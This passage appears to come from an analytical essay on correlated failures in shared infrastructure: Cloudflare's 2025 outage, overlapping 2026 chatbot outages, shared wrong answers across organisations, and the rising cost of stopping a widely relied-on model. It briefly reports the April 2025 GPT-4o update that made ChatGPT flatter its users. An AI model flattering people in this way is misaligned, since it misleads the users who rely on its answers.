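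The outage began at 11:20 UTC on 18 November. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file, and everything was working by 17:06. The engineers could in principle have rolled back sooner, but they first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions at the start, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on separate systems, went down at the same time by coincidence.

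Many of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to its control panel during the outage, which made it harder to change their settings. Amazon's customers had a similar problem when they could not ask for support. A customer's emergency plan should therefore not depend on the supplier whose failure it is meant to cover.

The same file caused two different failures. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its software, and websites on the new version showed error pages. On the old version, traffic kept flowing, but every visitor received a score of zero, which marked them as likely bots. Websites that used these scores to block bots would have turned away many real people. The error pages were obvious, but a shop on the old version might have noticed only low sales.

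Cloudflare planned to check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. ThousandEyes noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

### When AI providers fail

On 3 September 2026, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning in the United States. Outages are common, but it was unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The number of complaints does not show how many people lost access. The ChatGPT outage lasted 1 hour and 57 minutes, according to Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's incident log, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

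The programming tool Cursor had problems too, which it blamed on the outages of Claude and Grok. It uses models from several companies, which should have given it a fallback. Cursor's customers may have had no contract with the supplier of either model, so a supplier's market share can understate how many organisations depend on it.

The published explanations suggest separate causes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an outage at a computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic said it had found and fixed Claude's problem. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* found no confirmed evidence that one outside supplier was responsible, and reported that Grok's trouble began about 90 minutes before ChatGPT's. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or the companies shared a dependency that outsiders could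 not see.

Such dependencies are possible even between rivals. SpaceX, which runs the Memphis centre, had recently become one of Anthropic's infrastructure partners, according to Mint's *Is Claude down?*, a June report on an earlier outage. But the published explanations do not connect Claude's errors with Memphis. Alternatively, people who lost access to one chatbot may have overloaded another by switching to it, though no company reported this either.

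The overlap could have been chance. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that a monitoring service counted 45 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours. That is roughly 90 hours, or 4% of the time. If three companies each had incidents 4% of the time, independently, all three would have one at the same moment for about half an hour a year. But 44 of the 45 OpenAI incidents were minor, and three large outages would overlap by chance far less often. The evidence does not settle whether this overlap was chance.

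Other outages in 2026 show more clearly that models from one provider can fail together. On 24 August, Anthropic investigated simultaneous errors in Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API*. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, users could fall back on Opus 4.8, among other models, but in August that fallback would have been unreliable too. The four models may have made different mistakes, but customers reached all of them through the same company's systems.

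On 25 July an outage hit ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had merged the three into a single platform in May. In what appears to be its account of the same outage, OpenAI blames one incompatible update to an internal service that handled logins and other essential functions. Merging systems can save engineers' time, but it also lets one bad update reach more products.

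Running separate versions of a service for different groups of customers can keep an outage from reaching all of them. Mint reported that the version of Claude for government customers appeared to keep running during an outage on 23 June. A provider could offer hospitals or banks a similar separate version and update it at different times from everyone else's. This would not protect them from a fault in the model itself if they used the same model as other customers.

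### Would many organisations really be wrong together?

These were all outages. Customers noticed them almost immediately, and service returned within hours. Many organisations getting wrong answers at the same time would be a different kind of event, and probably a less uniform one.

Customers use a model for different tasks and check its work in different ways. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model, and a bad update makes it confuse dates. If only 200 of them use it for work that depends on dates, and 140 of those have a check that catches the errors, the fault harms the remaining 60. The damage could still be serious, but it would be much smaller than if the fault harmed all 1,000. The closest known example is probably the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update reached everyone who used ChatGPT, but the harm a person might suffer from the flattery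 depended on what they had asked about.

Checks add less variety if they also rely on AI. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work, a common way to evaluate models. The marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Changing a single model's settings may not add much variety either. Earlier research they cite found that one model's code varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve this.

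AI customers can switch suppliers quickly, whereas the 787's owners could not fit another company's battery overnight. Switching works well when a customer can see that its supplier has failed, but a customer whose model gives plausible wrong answers has no reason to switch. Even once somebody notices the errors, switching may not help if the next most accurate model shares many of them.

So far, the evidence for shared outages is much stronger than the evidence for shared wrong answers that cause harm in many sectors. This may be partly because outages are easier to notice. The websites on Cloudflare's old software had the same fault as the others that morning, but most accounts of the outage describe the error pages.

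Breeden said in her June speech that financial authorities should treat failures at several firms at once as more likely than before. She asked whether important firms should have completely separate systems to take over when the main ones fail, and whether one bank should be able to provide another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has arranged since 2022. She was thinking mainly of cyberattacks, but the same measures would help after an accident. They would help much less if the second bank depended on the same model or cloud region as the first.

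### When stopping is itself a disaster

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in one evening with little reported harm, but stopping a model that many sectors have relied on for years would itself cause an outage across those sectors. Someone would first have to decide that the fault was worse than the outage.

Suppose 10,000 organisations each use a model for 1,000 decisions a day, or 10 million in total, and each wrong decision costs $200. In the first year, staff can take over if the model is stopped, at an extra cost of $100 a day per organisation. Stopping it therefore costs $1 million a day in total, and saves money if the fault makes more than one decision in 2,000 wrong. Five years later, most of those staff have left. Stopping the model now leaves work undone and costs each organisation $2,000 a day, or $20 million in total, so it saves money only if more than one decision in 100 is wrong.

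The organisations have made the threshold for stopping the model 20 times higher without anyone discussing it. If one decision in 200 is wrong, the fault does $10 million of damage a day, and the sensible choice is to leave the model running while engineers look for a fix. The calculation understates the problem, because it assumes that stopping costs each organisation the same no matter how many others stop.

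Whoever orders the stop also has reason to hesitate, because people can easily connect the closed clinics and late payments with that person. Leaving the model running harms people scattered across many organisations, most of whom may never learn why their application failed or their dose was wrong.

Restoring a service can cause a new overload. After Amazon restored DynamoDB's address, its server-management system was overwhelmed by its own attempts to reconnect. Cloudflare's control panel slowed down again after the main repair because many customers tried to log in at once. Both companies had to restore service gradually or add capacity. If thousands of organisations had a day's work waiting for an AI model, they could overload it in the same way when it came back.

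OpenAI had a related problem in an outage of about 30 minutes, apparently the one that IsDown's *API Error Rates* (2026) dates to 4 March. According to OpenAI, an automatic safeguard had paused some changes to how its models shared computing capacity. Other programs kept adding changes to the queue, based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many servers out of use. Nothing had removed the outdated changes before the restart, whereas stock exchanges let traders cancel their orders during a halt.

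Some parts of a shared system are easier to stop than others. After its outage, Amazon switched off the faulty program that updated DynamoDB's addresses worldwide until the fault could be corrected. Customers could keep using DynamoDB because the existing addresses still worked. An AI provider could also turn off one ability, such as sending payments, and leave the rest of the model running. Or it could stop the model first for customers who had staff or another system ready, and give the others time to finish urgent work. To do that, it would need to know in advance which customers could manage without the model, and for how long.
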